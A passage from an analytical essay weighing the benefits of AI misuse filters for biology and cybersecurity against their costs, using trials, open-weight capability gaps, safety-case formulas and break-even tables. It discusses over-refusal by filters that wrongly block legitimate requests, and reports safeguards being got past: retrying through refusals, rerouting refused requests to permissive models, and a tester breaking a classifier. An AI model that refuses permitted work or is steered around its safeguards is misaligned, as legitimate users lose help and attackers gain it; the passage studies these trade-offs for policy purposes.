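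The trial is still a reason to be careful with developers' ratings. Models already outscored experts on written biology tests when it took place, but they didn't clearly help novices in the laboratory. A higher test score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than it seems. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may meet the old description but not the new one.

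### From ability to disaster

Someone who can grow a virus is still a long way from carrying out an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each. Language models mostly help with information, but several stages depend on physical materials or hands-on skill. Participants in the laboratory trial faced only part of this difficulty, because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

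If each of the six stages had a 30% chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 0.07% of the time. A model that raised the chance at the planning stage to 90% would triple this to about 0.22%. A filter that removed all of that help would prevent about 1.5 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. This calculation can understate the danger if an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%.

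Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence in biology is too thin to support real estimates for this chain, and they give no figure for the number of attempts or the casualties from a successful one.

### How many turn to another tool

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A filter on a commercial model therefore mainly protects against misuse of abilities that downloadable models don't yet have.

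In hacking, the best downloadable models trail closed models by about half a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best downloadable models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two groups used different tests, so the newer figure doesn't mean that the gap had widened again.

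The lead in general ability is sometimes shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lead of four months for the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Safeguards on downloadable models do little to prevent misuse. AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These models are also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with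 DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open-weight models can already do serious damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A filter on Claude or ChatGPT does not stop someone from doing the same with an open-weight model.

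Suppose a new hacking ability would cause $10 billion of damage a year, and downloadable models acquire it six months after commercial ones. A perfect filter on the commercial models could directly prevent at most about $5 billion of that damage. But AISI points out that defenders can use the delay to prepare. If they fix enough flaws in those six months to halve the later damage, the filter indirectly prevents another $5 billion in each year that the ability would have remained dangerous, so most of its benefit could come from this preparation.

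Nobody has measured how well defenders use that time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that people nicknamed "Black October". The number of disclosures is a poor measure of harm, because it may rise when attackers find more flaws or when defenders find and fix them first.

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. When its developers found that Claude refused some customers' requests, they began sending those requests to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days. In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals instead spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters blocked the work on stronger ones.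 Anthropic judged that the help from these models was mostly clerical. The filters therefore reduced the uplift, unless the researcher was also using another company's model.

### Turning filter strength into expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could base one on the time it takes to get past a safeguard. Testers try to get answers to a set of dangerous questions, and the developer records how many answers they get and how long it takes. The developer then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, measured in a separate test.

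The method converts this extra time into expected damage, R:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time t on the project, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The safeguard changes p(t). Suppose an attacker could ask an unguarded model Q questions a day, and getting around the safeguard for r questions takes E(r) extra days. The attacker then needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the chance of success that would take r/Q days without the safeguard.

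Suppose a project takes 200 questions at ten a day, and an attacker who asks them all has a 5% chance of success, while one who stops early has none. Without a safeguard, the project takes 20 days. If 60% of attackers would persist that long, 3% of all attempts succeed. If a safeguard adds 40 days and 15% of attackers would persist for all 60, the success rate drops to 0.75%, a fall of three quarters. But if it adds four days and 55% would persist for all 24, the success rate drops to 2.75%, a fall of 8%.

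Four days is a realistic figure for one part of the delay, because a tester took 30 hours, or about four working days, to find the one serious weakness in Anthropic's newest classifiers. Most attackers are less skilled than that tester and risk a ban while they search, so they would probably need longer. But they might need no time at all if someone else had published the method.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made a safeguard useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. A developer that repaired the safeguard within a month would therefore prevent most of the extra harm. If an attack needed only a few answers, the developer would have much less time.

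The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so it leaves out the state-backed scientists in Anthropic's cases. Its final result is the risk that the AI model adds with the safeguard in place, compared with a world without the AI model. To find the safeguard's benefit, a developer would have to subtract that result from the risk that the AI model adds without the safeguard.

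A developer making a safety case is supposed to choose pessimistic figures. That makes sense when the aim is to show that a risk is small, but it exaggerates a safeguard's benefit when the same estimate is weighed against side effects. If an estimate of harm is the product of five figures and each is three times too high, the estimate is 243 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf".

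Newer models of cyberattacks, such as those in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), separate the ways AI can add to harm by examining whether it lets attackers launch more attacks, succeed more often or hit more valuable targets. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to ask experts what a given test score implies for each of these factors, then run many simulations to get a range of outcomes.

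Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would increase the global cost of cybercrime by about $68 billion a year. They start from an estimated cost of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware, against which defenders also have good AI tools. If those tools offset half of the damage from such crimes, the increase falls to about $43 billion.

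The $68 billion is not an estimate of the harm that any filter prevents. That depends on how much the filter reduces attackers' effective access, for which Anterola and colleagues had only their own guesses. They calculate that a developer would have to cut access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, but they don't claim that any existing safeguard does this.

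### A break-even calculation

Even when nobody knows how much harm a safeguard prevents, a developer can calculate how much it would have to prevent to justify its costs. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 50,000 requests a day and each mistake costs the user $1, for a total of $18.25 million a year. If the filter guards against a catastrophe that would do $100 billion of damage, it breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability of that catastrophe by about 0.018 percentage points ($18.25 million divided by $100 billion), or about 1 in 5,500.

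The next table varies each assumption tenfold in both directions.

| Assumption changed | Yearly cost of wrong blocks | Reduction in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18 million | 0.018 points |
| 5,000 wrong blocks a day | $1.8 million | 0.0018 points |
| 500,000 wrong blocks a day | $183 million | 0.18 points |
| 10 cents per wrong block | $1.8 million | 0.0018 points |
| $10 per wrong block | $183 million | 0.18 points |
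| $10 billion catastrophe | $18 million | 0.18 points |
| $1 trillion catastrophe | $18 million | 0.0018 points |
| All three less favourable to the filter | $1.8 billion | 18 points |
| All three more favourable to the filter | $183,000 | 0.000018 points |

Each change alone moves the break-even point tenfold, but together they move it a thousandfold in either direction. A filter would almost certainly not be worth having if it had to lower the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points to break even, but it might well be if it had to lower it by only one chance in 5.5 million.

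The filter also adds computing costs to the cost of wrong blocks. If the service spends $5 billion a year on computing and the filter increases that by 1%, the extra $50 million raises the required reduction from 0.018 to 0.068 points.

We can judge whether a filter could achieve such a reduction by following the chain from attempts to harm. The figures below are invented. In both columns, the unguarded model makes an attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the filter removes half of that increase, and half the attackers it stops switch to an equally good tool.

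| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of catastrophe per attempt, without AI | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Added by the unguarded model, per attempt | 0.04 points | 0.004 points |
| Added by the unguarded model, per year | 0.8 points | 0.008 points |
| Removed by the filter if nobody switches | 0.4 points | 0.004 points |
| Removed by the filter after switching | 0.2 points | 0.002 points |
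| Yearly benefit | $200 million | $2 million |

The benefit is about 11 times the $18 million cost of wrong blocks on the higher estimate, and about a ninth of that cost on the lower one. The evidence on biology doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth. A developer could learn more from a better count of serious attempts than from a more precise false-positive rate.

Safeguards are easier to justify when the harm they prevent is frequent. If Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $68 billion a year were right, a filter that reduced attackers' effective access by 1% would prevent about $680 million of damage a year, 37 times the cost of the wrong blocks. If the estimate were 100 times too high, the same filter would prevent about $7 million a year, less than the cost of the wrong blocks.

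### When nobody can observe the catastrophe

Critics can object that this kind of calculation justifies any side effect. If the filter's defender says that the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the filter is justified if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by only one chance in 5.5 million, and no evidence could show that it doesn't. The objection resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

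A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the filter works or that it was unnecessary. By the rule of three, it would take about 16,000 such years to show that the yearly probability of a catastrophe was below 0.018%.

One reply is to judge each expansion of a filter by the benefit and cost it adds. Suppose a narrow filter wrongly blocks 5,000 requests a day and lowers the annual probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. A medium filter blocks 50,000 and lowers it by 0.025 points, and a broad one blocks 500,000 and lowers it by 0.0255 points. The narrow filter prevents $20 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $1.8 million. The medium filter adds $5 million of benefit for another $16 million, and the broad one adds only $500,000 for another $164 million, so neither expansion is worth its added cost.

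In this example, the broad filter would be justified only if the catastrophe would cost more than about $33 trillion. But the filter's side effects may also include catastrophic risks. A broad biology filter could delay a vaccine, and a broad cybersecurity filter could stop someone from repairing a power grid's software in time. If the last tightening raised the probability of an equally bad disaster by more than the 0.0005 points it removed from the original risk, it would do more harm than good, however large the catastrophe.

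Critics can also demand evidence for the claimed change in probability. Developers can't observe it directly, but they can test the steps that lead to it. For example, they could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and add a group that uses a model with its filters on. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 17% would take about 150 people per group. Detecting a rise to 9.4%, a 1.4-fold effect, would take about 1,500 per group. The larger trial would be expensive, but its cost could be weighed against the $18 million a year that a filter costs its users.

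A developer could also say in advance which results would lead it to loosen the filter. If skilled attackers got the same help from a downloadable model, or if testers repeatedly got past the filter in an hour, the developer should lower its estimate of the filter's benefit. If no result would change the estimate, the developer is relying on the size of the catastrophe alone. Weak evidence of a benefit does not show that the benefit is zero, which matters especially for a new model that could do irreversible harm before anyone finishes a trial. But such evidence supports a temporary filter with a review date better than a permanent one.

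A more precise filter can sometimes provide the same protection while wrongly blocking fewer requests, which is an improvement however large the potential catastrophe. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter, which cut fallbacks by about 85%, is this kind of change.

It is hard to show that the protection is the same. If a change of that size reduced 50,000 wrong blocks a day to 7,500, it would save users about $15.5 million a year. A rise of 0.0155 percentage points in the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe would cancel out that saving, and no test on sample prompts could detect so small a rise. The developer therefore has to judge whether the newly allowed answers could help an attacker.

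A filter's precision is also limited when helpful and harmful requests are identical. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify what such users intend, and that it also needs information about the person and their institution. In these fields, a developer can get more protection for each wrong refusal by vetting users than by further refining the filter.
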